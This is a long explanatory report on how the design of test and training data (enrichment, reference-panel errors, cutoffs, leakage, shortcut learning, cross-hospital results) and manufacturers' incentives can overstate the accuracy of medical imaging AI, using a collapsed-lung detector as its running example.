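A company can inflate its measured accuracy by taking its diseased and healthy cases from different places. If all the collapsed lungs in the test came from the hospital with the higher scores and all the healthy X-rays came from elsewhere, the AUC would rise from 0.84 to 0.90 entirely because of the difference in machines. This could easily happen by accident, for example if a company takes its collapsed-lung X-rays from intensive care units, where staff use portable machines, and its healthy X-rays from outpatient clinics.

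The choice of source can even change which model looks best. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares seven types of model trained on one public collection of chest X-rays. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 on other X-rays from that collection, and from 0.56 to 0.70 on a different collection. The models ranked first and last on the original collection swapped places on the other. A company that tested all seven on only one of these collections could therefore easily have picked the wrong model, although differences in labelling may explain some of the drop in AUC.

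A good overall result can hide gaps like these, as it did for the portable X-rays. Homeyer and colleagues call this hidden stratification and report that performance on some subsets can differ by more than 20%.

### The reference standard

In the test from the first section, the software flagged 180 of 200 collapsed lungs and correctly left 760 of 800 other X-rays unflagged. Suppose the reference panel had missed 20 more collapsed lungs that showed only as thin rims of air. If the software missed them too, they are among the 760 apparent successes. The true sensitivity is then 180 of 220, or 82%, instead of the reported 90%, while the specificity hardly changes.

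If the software had flagged those 20 X-rays, they would be among its 40 apparent false alarms. Its true sensitivity would be 200 of 220, or 91%, and its true specificity would be 97% instead of the measured 95%. The same number of panel errors can therefore make the software look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely when the panel has only the images that the software analyses. CT scans would show some small collapsed lungs that no radiologist could find on an X-ray, so the software's measured sensitivity would probably be lower if CT were the standard.

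IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in its trial, while an almost identical system had reached 97% in an earlier laboratory study. The trial used a stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts had judged the same photographs as the software. For the trial's reference standard, experienced photographers took separate stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to this change, and also to better image quality in the reference photographs and the trial's prospective design, which reduced selection effects. The two studies don't show how much each factor contributed.

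The trial also included a second type of scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. These scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, and the experts had recognised it from the photographs in only 6 of them. The software gave a positive result for 16 of the 19. Adding the scans to the reference standard lowered the software's overall sensitivity only slightly, to 85.9%, so a stricter standard does not always reduce measured sensitivity by much.

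The software's output can also influence panel members if they see it before they decide. Researchers call it incorporation bias when the result under test helps determine the reference verdict. Reviewers can check for it only if a study reports who saw what, and many don't. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood marker for infection in newborns, found information about masking in only two. For AI, Elfer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they recruited the experts, what connection the experts had with the developer and how the study resolved disagreements. They add that experts sometimes label images with help from another AI model, which developers should also describe.

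### A cutoff chosen on the test data

If engineers try many cutoffs on the test cases instead of the tuning data and report the one with the best results, the reported accuracy partly reflects luck. They often choose the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), Levis, Bhandari and colleagues treated the data of 44,503 people as a complete population, drew 1,000 simulated studies of each of several sizes from it, and picked the depression questionnaire's best cutoff in each study. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people, 4.9 points with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value.

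Only about 10% of those people had major depression, so a study of 100 people had about ten cases. The hypothetical company has 200 cases of collapsed lung, as many cases as a depression study of about 2,000 people would have had. If the pattern carries over to AI scores, chance would probably inflate the company's sensitivity by less than two percentage points.

The company could do more damage by fitting the cutoff to an unusual hospital. At the hospital whose machines raise every score by 0.5, a cutoff of 1.78 restores specificity to 90% and sensitivity to 60%. But if the company ships the product with that cutoff, the software will catch only 46% of the same mix of collapsed lungs at an ordinary hospital.

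### How common the disease is

Sensitivity describes only diseased cases and specificity only healthy ones, so adding more of either kind does not in itself change them. It does change how often a flag is right, which is called the positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of cases with the disease,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If half of 1,000 patients have a disease, a product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 450 patients and wrongly flags 50, so 90% of its flags are correct. If only 5% have the disease, the same product correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, so 32% of its flags are correct.

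The invented company's test set makes the product's flags look more reliable in the same way. With 200 collapsed lungs among 1,000 X-rays, 180 of the product's 220 flags were right, or 82%. In a stream of X-rays like Milvue's, where 7.5% showed a collapsed lung, a product with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about 59% of the time it flagged one. That may still be acceptable for software that only moves X-rays up a queue, but a hospital that expected 82% would get a larger share of false alarms than it expected.

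Prevalence and case mix also tend to change together, because places with more disease often have sicker patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues write that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Putting a realistic prevalence into the formula therefore solves only part of the problem, because sensitivity and specificity may need correcting too.

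### The best of several tests

A company could also run several tests and submit only the best one. Suppose the software's true AUC is 0.85 and each test has a standard error of 0.03, so results typically differ from the true value by about 0.03. A test with 70 diseased and 280 healthy cases would be roughly that precise. The highest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the company would report an average AUC of about 0.885. The average would be 0.867 with two tests and 0.896 with ten.

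The effect on the chance of passing is larger. If the company needs an AUC of 0.88, a single test has a 16% chance of reaching it, while the chance that at least one of five tests does is 58%.

Larger test sets reduce this effect, because quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error, but they don't remove real differences between test sets. If the software's true AUC also varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.04, the results of five small tests at different hospitals would have a combined standard deviation of 0.05, and the best would average 0.908. Even with unlimited cases at each hospital, the best of the five would still average about 0.897.

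How often manufacturers do this is unknown, but research papers show that the conditions for it are common. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) concludes that the usual sample sizes in the field are often too small to support claims that one method beats another. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers often call an AUC "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, which may tempt them to re-analyse their data until it passes one of these thresholds.

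The smallest studies also tend to report the best results. Of the models reviewed in *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, the four with AUCs above 0.90 all came from single-hospital studies of 82 to 539 patients. Two studies with 6,236 and 30,926 patients reported AUCs of 0.68 and 0.71. The review attributes this pattern to overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training data. Selective publication of lucky results would produce the same pattern, and the published figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

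### Legitimate enrichment and how to correct for it

For rare conditions, enrichment may be the only practical option. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that they felt they had to recruit children with and without it separately, although they knew this design is prone to spectrum bias.

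Researchers may also choose test cases to find out where a model fails. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 radiology cases chosen for their difficulty and acknowledged the resulting spectrum bias. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, as long as nobody treats the score as an estimate of accuracy in routine work. Choosing hard cases makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary ones, so a company with a commercial interest has little reason to hide the selection.

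To make an enriched result apply to ordinary patients, a company can measure sensitivity separately for each kind of case and then weight the results by how common each kind is in the intended-use population. Suppose it tests 100 easy and 100 hard collapsed lungs, while 80% of those in practice are easy. The corrected sensitivity is

0.8 × 88.8% + 0.2 × 31.5% = 77.3%.

The extra hard cases are useful because they make the weakest figure, 31.5%, more precise. With 100 hard cases, its 95% interval is about 9 points either way. A representative sample of 200 would contain only 40 hard cases, widening the interval to about 14 points either way.

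This correction works only if the company knows the true proportions and if its hard cases are typical of hard cases in practice. It can find the proportions by grading a consecutive series of X-rays for severity, which doesn't require running the software. Checking that the hard cases are typical is more difficult, and cases taken from a teaching collection probably wouldn't be.

*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that researchers can't calculate predictive values when they draw diseased and healthy people from a source population of unknown size. The company can avoid this problem by sampling from a complete record. For example, it could take every X-ray showing a collapsed lung from a year's examinations and one in ten of the rest, then count each X-ray in the second group ten times. Products that output a probability of disease need a similar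 adjustment if developers built them on data in which disease was more common than it is among the intended patients. Chen and colleagues call this adjustment prevalence scaling.

The IDx-DR team recruited 319 of its 819 participants through enrichment. Of those 319, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the rest. Correcting for enrichment raised the software's measured specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%. The small change suggests that the healthy participants recruited through enrichment were only slightly harder to classify than the other healthy participants.

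### What a reviewer can detect

With a full description of the sample, a reviewer can correct or at least notice many of these distortions. The reviewer can use the number of diseased and healthy cases to recalculate the predictive value at a realistic prevalence. With results by severity, a reviewer who knows the real proportions can also reweight the case mix. If the company accounts for every patient, the reviewer can count the excluded ones as errors and see how far the accuracy falls. A protocol with a reliable date shows whether the company chose its cutoff before the test, and a table of disease by hospital and scanner would show whether the diseased and healthy cases came from different sources.

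*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review of 100 studies, found that 99 had at least one area with a high or uncertain risk of bias or with doubts about whether the results applied to the intended patients. Only 48 reported enough for the reviewers to pool their results.

Some distortions in test data don't show up even in a good description of the data. Homeyer and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily compare recorded features, such as age and scanner type, with the target population, but that bias in the images themselves is harder to find. One technique is to remove the diseased area from every image and train a simple model on what is left. If that model still performs better than chance, the images contain clues to the answer other than the disease. A reviewer needs access to the images to run this check.

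Errors that the reference panel shares with the software are just as hard to measure. A reviewer who reads that the panel saw only the X-rays can suspect such errors, but would need CT scans or follow-up records to count them. The reviewer also cannot tell from the description of one test how many others the company ran.

A reviewer also can't easily see how a company chose cases within a category. Suppose its archive holds 200 X-rays that show a thin rim of air, and the software flags 63 of them, or 32%. If the company keeps only the 100 X-rays that the software scored highest, all 63 will be among them, and the sensitivity for these hard cases will double to 63%. The FDA considers this kind of selection inappropriate, but it could be hard to detect because the 100 X-rays could match the full 200 in size of collapse, patient age, hospital and scanner. To catch it, the reviewer would need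 a record of every X-ray that the company ran through the software before choosing the test set.

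## How the choice of training data limits what a test can show

A test can show how often software is right without showing why. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one portable machine, and software trained there has learned to recognise that machine's images. The software could flag most of the hospital's collapsed lungs by recognising the machine, without detecting the collapse itself, and a test on other X-rays from the same hospital would still give a high sensitivity. Chen and colleagues use the term "fatal" for an extreme case of this confounding, in which every diseased patient's image comes from one instrument and a label on the image identifies that instrument.

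A large random sample of the intended-use population would expose the fault, because it would include images of collapsed lungs taken on other machines. Companies rarely have such a sample and usually test on archives from a few hospitals. A regulator who wants to know what a test could have missed therefore needs to know something about the training data too.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test cases reached the model during training. This can happen when the same image is in both the training and test sets, or when the two sets contain different images of the same patient.

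The invented company would cause leakage if it shuffled its 30,000 X-rays and set 1,000 aside for testing. Patients with a collapsed lung often have several X-rays, because doctors check whether the lung has re-expanded. If a patient in the test set has four X-rays in the archive, the chance that the other three are all in the test set too is about (1/30)³, or 1 in 27,000. The model has almost certainly trained on a labelled X-ray of the same ribs and collapsed lung, perhaps taken the day before.

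A test can greatly overstate a model's accuracy when closely related images appear in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment on brain scans, each of which consists of many nearly identical slices. Dividing the slices at random between training and test sets inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four data sets. In another experiment, on microscope images of tissue, the inflation reached 41%.

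Public data sets often include images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a popular collection for classifying brain tumours. Part of it comes from an older release of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Of the 201 test images that could be traced to that release, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set. The score on such a test can't be read as accuracy on new patients, although the overlap alone doesn't show how far off it is.

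A company can keep the same patient out of both the training and test sets by assigning whole patients, not individual images, to one set or the other. But the two sets can still share hospitals. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced patients and hospitals through public collections of tissue slides. One collection had no patient in both sets, but every test patient came from a hospital that had also supplied training slides. Each laboratory stains and scans tissue in its own way, and earlier researchers had identified the source hospital from the images with an AUC of up to 0.998. Testing at new sites, as the FDA recommends, addresses both kinds of overlap.

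### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something in the image that is correlated with the disease but isn't part of it. This can happen because training rewards any pattern that reduces the error, whether it is a medical sign or a coincidence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists documented examples, including the make of an MRI scanner, the ink surgeons put on skin near a suspicious mole, and the "left" and "right" markers on X-rays.

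*Label leakage through file headers* (2026) describes an AI model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays by relying on facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures. The scanner model could be identified perfectly from the images (AUC 1.00). The AI's fracture predictions fell to chance on a test set where the patient and hospital facts were no longer associated with fractures.

For collapsed lungs, the best-known shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. In one widely used public data set, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. A model can do well on those X-rays by finding the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that collapsed-lung models gave higher scores to X-rays with drains whether or not the lung had collapsed.

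This fault is a problem in triage software because the patients who need the alert have not yet been diagnosed and so have no drain. Suppose that 160 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the invented company's test set had drains, and that the software detected 156 of those and 24 of the other 40. Its overall sensitivity would still be 90% (180 of 200), but it would be 60% among the untreated patients, for whom the hospital bought the software.

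Manufacturers sometimes offer heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the result, as reassurance that a model relied on the right part of the image. The evidence for this is weak. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. On a set of Stanford findings, the hottest point of the better model's heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline 58% of the time, compared with 89% for points marked by radiologists. Adding a measure of how closely the heatmap concentrated on the chest hardly improved the detection of wrong answers at any of the three sites.

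### Shared confounders

A shortcut is easiest to miss when the same false cue is correlated with the correct answer in both the training and test data, because relying on it then raises the model's test score.

The AUC formula from the previous section shows how misleading this can be. Say the real signs of a collapsed lung separate diseased from healthy X-rays by a gap of d = 1.4 standard deviations. A model that uses only those signs has an AUC of Φ(1.4/√2) = 0.84. In the company's archive, diseased and healthy patients also came from different wards with different machines, and the look of the images separates the two groups by a further c = 2. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and the model combines them in the best possible way, the gap grows to

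√(d² + c²) = √(1.96 + 4) = 2.44,

and the AUC rises to 0.96. At a hospital that uses the same machines for everyone, the look of the images carries no information about the disease. The model still gives it weight, so it only adds noise. The gap shrinks to

d²/√(d² + c²) = 0.80,

and the AUC drops to 0.71. A company that compared the two models on its own archive would pick the one with 0.96 over the one with 0.84, and would ship the worse product.

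Archives like this are common. In a public brain-tumour collection described in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), almost all the images without a tumour come from one source. Even a careful split of such a collection will leave the same cue in both parts. In *SpurBreast*, Won (2025) deliberately created this problem for research by choosing breast scans so that ethnicity correlated with the presence of a tumour in both the training and tuning sets.

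Removing the cues one by one is difficult. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on chest X-rays. The researchers dealt with differences in age and image processing and cropped the images to the lungs, but their models still learned to recognise the source of the data. One possible reason they give is that a hospital may keep a particular X-ray machine in its COVID ward.

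Testing a model at a different hospital exposes its reliance on a cue found only at the first. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a second source, and the same happened when the researchers swapped the two sources. But an outside test doesn't expose reliance on cues that are the same everywhere. Hospitals in Boston, Houston and Seattle all put drains into patients with collapsed lungs, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung could score well at all three. A separate result for patients without drains would reveal this shortcut, and a reviewer is more likely to ask for one after reading that most of the training cases with collapsed lungs had drains.

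### The collapsed-lung experiment at three hospitals

In 2021, researchers at Stanford measured how much the choice of training hospital matters. They trained three collapsed-lung detectors, all using the same type of model, on X-rays from one hospital each: the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, Stanford Health Care in California, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then tested each detector on new patients from its own hospital and on patients from the other two. The experiment accompanied their review of FDA-authorised devices in *Nature Medicine*. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2021) gives a full set of results for the same three hospitals. The table shows the AUCs.

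| Trained at | Tested in Boston | Tested at Stanford | Tested at the NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.895 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Stanford | 0.865 | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| NIH | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.884 |

The three detectors perform almost equally well on patients from their own hospitals, with AUCs between 0.884 and 0.897. A company that tested each detector only on those patients would have had no reason to think the NIH detector inferior. But the NIH detector's AUC fell by 0.147 in Boston and 0.135 at Stanford, while the other two detectors' AUCs fell by between 0.032 and 0.059 on other hospitals' patients.

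The Boston column is the most useful part of the table because its test cases stay the same and only the training data change. The results range from 0.737 to 0.895, so hard test cases in Boston can't explain the NIH detector's low score. The size of the effect varies between versions of the experiment. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) reports that the Stanford-trained detector was almost 10% less accurate at the other sites, about twice the loss in this table.

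To explain the losses, Wu and colleagues then resampled the outside hospital's X-rays to match the home hospital's on one factor after another, such as patients' ages or other illnesses, and measured how much the loss shrank. For the NIH detector in Boston, differences in the direction from which staff took the X-ray accounted for 0.053 of the 0.147 loss, other illnesses for 0.028, and age and sex together for only 0.006. About 0.059 remained unexplained. On average across the six pairings, the recorded factors explained only 27% of the loss. Part of the rest may come from the labels rather than the detectors, since each data set derived its labels differently and one outside estimate put the errors in the Boston labels at up to 15%.

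The losses also differed between groups of patients. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that among Boston patients, the AUC was higher for white patients than for Black patients by 0.024 with the Boston-trained detector, and by 0.043 and 0.109 with the other two. The brief attributes the variation in accuracy between hospitals to patient demographics. That claim seems too strong, because age and sex explained so little of the variation and the team couldn't test race, which was missing from some of the data. Drains may also explain some gaps between groups. In *Slicing Through Bias*, a difference in accuracy between men and women was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

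Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, repeated the experiment and added retraining. The NIH detector's AUC fell from 0.848 at the NIH to 0.645 in Boston. After further training on 5,000 Boston X-rays, its AUC rose to 0.883 in Boston but dropped to 0.691 at the NIH. The choice of training hospitals therefore partly determines where the product will work.

### More recent cross-hospital studies

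Newer results are mostly better than the NIH detector's, at least by AUC. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that a chest X-ray system from Thailand had an average AUC of 0.994 at the developers' institution and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. Sensitivity fell more than AUC did, to an average of 82% at the outside hospitals.

Chapagai and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same pattern in November 2026. The average AUC of one of their NIH-trained models fell modestly, from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, for the same eight findings. But with the cutoff set on NIH data, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% at the NIH to under 1% at Stanford. The model still ranked the Stanford X-rays well for that condition, with an AUC above 0.82, but nearly all the X-rays showing fluid scored below the cutoff. A hospital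 using the model with that cutoff would have received almost no alerts for the condition.

Models sometimes score higher on outside data. On X-rays from Hanoi, the same model's average AUC for ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because panels of five radiologists had labelled those X-rays, whereas software had labelled the NIH ones by searching written reports. The models in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) also scored higher on outside X-rays than on the challenge's internal ones. The organisers had enriched the outside set and had radiologists confirm its cases, and they warn against concluding that the models generalise well.

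Broader training data seem to help. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), preliminary training on unlabelled X-rays from more than one source raised the AUC by about 0.095 at a site left out of training. A technique meant to make the model ignore hospital-specific features of the images sometimes improved results, but not reliably.

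### Products built on general-purpose models

All these checks assume that the manufacturer knows what the model was trained on. But a manufacturer can build its product on a general-purpose model that another company trained on enormous amounts of text and images, many of them from the internet, and that company may not disclose the training data. Even if the manufacturer keeps its own training and test sets strictly apart, the test set may still include cases that the general-purpose model was trained on.

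The risk is greatest with public test cases, which companies use. According to Innolitics, one 510(k) submission for software that flags collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs relied on public test images from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, the same three institutions as in the Stanford experiment.

Zhang and colleagues compared training collections for models that answer questions about tissue slides with the public tests for those models, and found that one collection contained every patient in one test and 92% of the patients in another. They could check only the later stage of training, because the data used for the first stage are typically not public. In these systems the part that processes images is fixed after the first stage, so later training can't remove a hospital's signature from that part's output.

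Outsiders can look for signs of contamination without seeing the training data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, used a test based on the order of the questions. A model that has not trained on a set of questions should assign their published order no higher probability than any other order. For one general-purpose model and one medical test set, only 4 of 10,000 random orders were as probable as the published one, which suggests that the model had trained on the set. On another set, all five models tested showed the effect, while an older model without medical training did not. A third set appeared uncontaminated.

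However, two of their four methods failed because they gave the same warning for the older model, which could hardly have been trained on the medical questions. A method based on image similarity flagged up to a fifth of the images in one set, but the team inspected the 20 most suspicious and found similar views of different patients and no clear duplicates. Such methods can support a suspicion that a model was trained on test data, but they can't prove that it wasn't. It is more reliable for the model's maker to disclose its training data, if necessary in a confidential file, or for the manufacturer to test on unpublished cases collected after training ended.

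### The argument for leaving training data free

Some researchers think regulators should not regulate the composition of training data. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring representative training data. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers, and Doms works for the product testing and certification company TÜV Austria. They call it a fallacy that a representative training set guarantees a fair or accurate model, because training doesn't give each case equal influence and the result depends on complicated correlations that nobody can predict from a description of the data. Developers also have good reasons to depart from representativeness, for example by adding rare cases or artificial images. The paper calls rules that restrict this freedom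 "at best futile and at worst counterproductive".

A model can work well on patients from a country that supplied little of its training data, as Qure.ai's software did on American X-rays after training mostly on Indian ones. Even a model trained on a representative set of hospital patients could learn to identify collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains used to treat them, because many real patients with collapsed lungs have drains.

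But Nessler and colleagues attach demanding conditions to the test that is to replace rules on training data:

- The developer defines the intended use precisely enough, down to the X-ray machine and the positioning of patients, for someone else to draw random cases from it.
- Minimum performance requirements follow from an analysis of the risks.
- The test cases are independent random samples, drawn after training, and no information about them has reached the model or its engineers. For this reason the three also object to fixed test sets.

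Under those conditions, a shortcut that fails in the intended-use population lowers the score, whether or not the regulator knows where the shortcut came from. Few tests of medical AI come close to meeting those conditions, since the manufacturer usually picks archived cases and proposes its own pass mark. The population also changes after the test, as *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* points out, and large, diverse test sets are hard to obtain.

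Even a proper random sample can include too few patients from a subgroup to reveal a fault. At the rate in Milvue's French stream, 1,000 random X-rays would include about 75 collapsed lungs. If a fifth of those patients had no drain, sensitivity for untreated patients would be estimated from 15 cases, and a result of 60% would have a confidence interval from about 35% to 85%. The company would need to sample more untreated patients deliberately, which Nessler and colleagues allow if it adjusts the figures accordingly. But someone must first suspect that drains matter, and the training data are an obvious place to look for signs of this.

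The objection is to rules on what a training set may contain, and it explicitly excludes legal duties of transparency. It therefore applies much more strongly to the AI Act's demand for representative training data than to the FDA's request that manufacturers describe their training data. A reviewer can use that description to decide which hospitals and subgroups the test must cover, while the manufacturer remains free to train the model however it likes.

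## What incentives act on the manufacturer

A manufacturer can accidentally build a test set that overstates its software's accuracy, because the cases that are cheapest to collect are often also easy to classify. It can also choose easy cases deliberately. Cheaper data and clearer guidance would help prevent the accidental bias, but they would not stop a company from leaving out X-rays it knows its software would misread.

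### Convenience and intent

Many samples are probably narrow because getting images from each additional hospital takes work. The invented company must negotiate a contract with each hospital, and hospital staff must then find the images and remove patients' names. Suppose a large teaching hospital can supply 200 images of collapsed lungs and a small community hospital can supply 20. The company can fill its test set through one contract with the teaching hospital or ten with small hospitals, and it has reason to prefer the single contract even if it never considers accuracy.

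Labelling costs also favour small, enriched test sets. If three radiologists each spend two minutes on every X-ray, labelling 1,000 X-rays takes 100 hours. Labelling 2,700 consecutive X-rays, which would contain about 200 collapsed lungs, takes 270 hours. For a rare disease, the company may have no choice of hospital because only a few specialist centres see enough cases. The patients at those centres may be unusual.

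Privacy law slows data sharing. Sitek and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had "sharp teeth" and that companies and universities were only then learning to share large amounts of data safely. They suggest federated learning as a partial remedy, in which the model trains inside each hospital so that patients' data never leave it. A company could test its software the same way, but each hospital would still have to cooperate and somebody would have to label the cases.

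Sitek and colleagues wrote mostly from inside the industry, so they had some interest in presenting narrow data as unavoidable. But they concede that testing on similar patients from one or a few hospitals may not be good enough for a commercial product, though it is acceptable in a research paper that discloses this.

None of the studies described so far found a manufacturer deliberately choosing easy cases for a submission. This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because the proof would usually be a record of discarded test runs, which the company holds. The FDA put many submissions for detection software on hold over deficient testing, but the testing could have been deficient for reasons other than deliberate selection.

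Clinical trials, where chance is supposed to decide which patients get the treatment, provide better evidence. An early presentation of *Strategic Sample Selection* by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) cites a finding by Schulz and colleagues that trials exaggerated treatment effects by as much as 41% when they failed to hide upcoming assignments properly. It also cites Berger's account of how researchers can get around randomisation. If a trial assigns patients in blocks of four, two to each group, a doctor who has seen the first three assignments can work out the fourth and save that place for a suitable patient. Tampering may not explain all of the 41%, and this evidence doesn't concern medical AI, but it suggests that some people with a stake in a result will choose the sample when they can.

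Much of what happens in companies may be hard to classify as either honest data cleaning or manipulation. Suppose a company tests its software at four hospitals and gets a poor result at one. Its engineers check only that hospital's images for faults, find some, as they would in almost any archive, and drop the hospital. Everyone involved could honestly believe that they had removed bad data, but the reported accuracy would still be too high.

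### When a poor product is worth testing

Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the regulator, has to rely on an agent, here the company, that knows more and wants something different. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, ask when a company that knows its product is worthless would still pay to test it. Let p be the chance that the product passes by luck, R the profit if it passes, and C the cost of the test. A company that cares only about its average profit will apply if

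p × R > C.

Suppose a worthless version of the collapsed-lung software has a 2.5% chance of passing, and authorisation would bring in $40 million before testing costs. The chance of passing is then worth $1 million on average. The manufacturer could therefore expect to profit from a $0.5 million retrospective test on archived X-rays, but not from a $5 million trial.

| Tests | Chance of passing at least once | Average profit from passing | Cost | Net |
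|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrospective test | 2.5% | $1.0m | $0.5m | +$0.5m |
| Five retrospective tests | 11.9% | $4.8m | $2.5m | +$2.3m |
| One trial | 2.5% | $1.0m | $5m | −$4.0m |
| Five trials | 11.9% | $4.8m | $25m | −$20.2m |

The chance of passing at least once in five independent tries is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. If the company can repeat the retrospective test without limit, it should keep testing until it passes. That takes 40 tests and costs $20 million on average, which leaves $20 million in profit from a product that doesn't work. A regulator who saw the 39 failures would presumably refuse the product, but the company submits only the last test.

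Bates and colleagues give the example of a $10 million drug trial that 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval brings $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If ineffective candidates outnumbered effective ones by 20 to 1 and all of them applied, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective. The trial's error rate is 5% in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from the error rate alone how many ineffective drugs it is approving.

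Bates and colleagues then apply the formula to simplified versions of the FDA's rules for drugs, assuming $50 million in trial costs. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, and testing one is profitable only if it could earn more than about $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance rises to almost 5% and the threshold falls to about $1 billion. They describe this second rule as looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

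To deter worthless products, the regulator has to keep their chance of passing at or below C/R. For the invented company, that limit is 1.25% with the $0.5 million test and 12.5% with the $5 million trial. So a cheap test on archived images should have a stricter pass mark than an expensive trial, because the company risks less money on it.

A regulator could also make the test more expensive, but this would keep out good products with small markets. Suppose software for a rare disease works well, has an 80% chance of passing and would earn $5 million if approved. Its expected earnings are $4 million, so the company won't pay $5 million for a trial. Manufacturers' complaints about the cost of evidence are self-interested, but this example supports them.

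### Sample size, stopping and private knowledge

In the basic model, the company only decides whether to apply. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also lets it choose how many patients to test, but leaves out falsified results. In this model, a company whose product is worse than the existing standard will choose the smallest sample the regulator allows, because a small test is cheaper and a worse product is more likely to pass it by luck. This is a reason for regulators to set a minimum sample size for medical AI. The binding US rule for triage software requires only "sufficient numbers".

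The model also produces a critical pass mark, at which a company with a product exactly as good as the existing standard breaks even. Any stricter pass mark only turns away good products, because companies with bad ones have already stayed away. Hossain and colleagues calculated this critical value for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines from public estimates of costs and revenues. They conclude that the usual threshold, a p-value of 0.05, is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the drug were no better than the standard. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, the critical value was between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the usual threshold may deter companies with effective but less profitable drugs.

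The calculation is weak support for the model. Revenue estimates for cancer drugs alone run from $1.5 billion to $50 billion, a range so wide that the usual threshold was likely to fit somewhere in it. The calculation also includes no observations of companies deciding whether to apply, which is the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

Another extension deals with companies that check their results as they come in and stop when the results look good. With a fixed pass mark, a company could keep adding data until its product passed by chance. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out which reward schemes still deter worthless products. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, called an e-process, built so that a worthless product's expected score is at most 1 whenever the company stops. The chance that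 such a product ever reaches a score of *a* is then at most 1/*a*.

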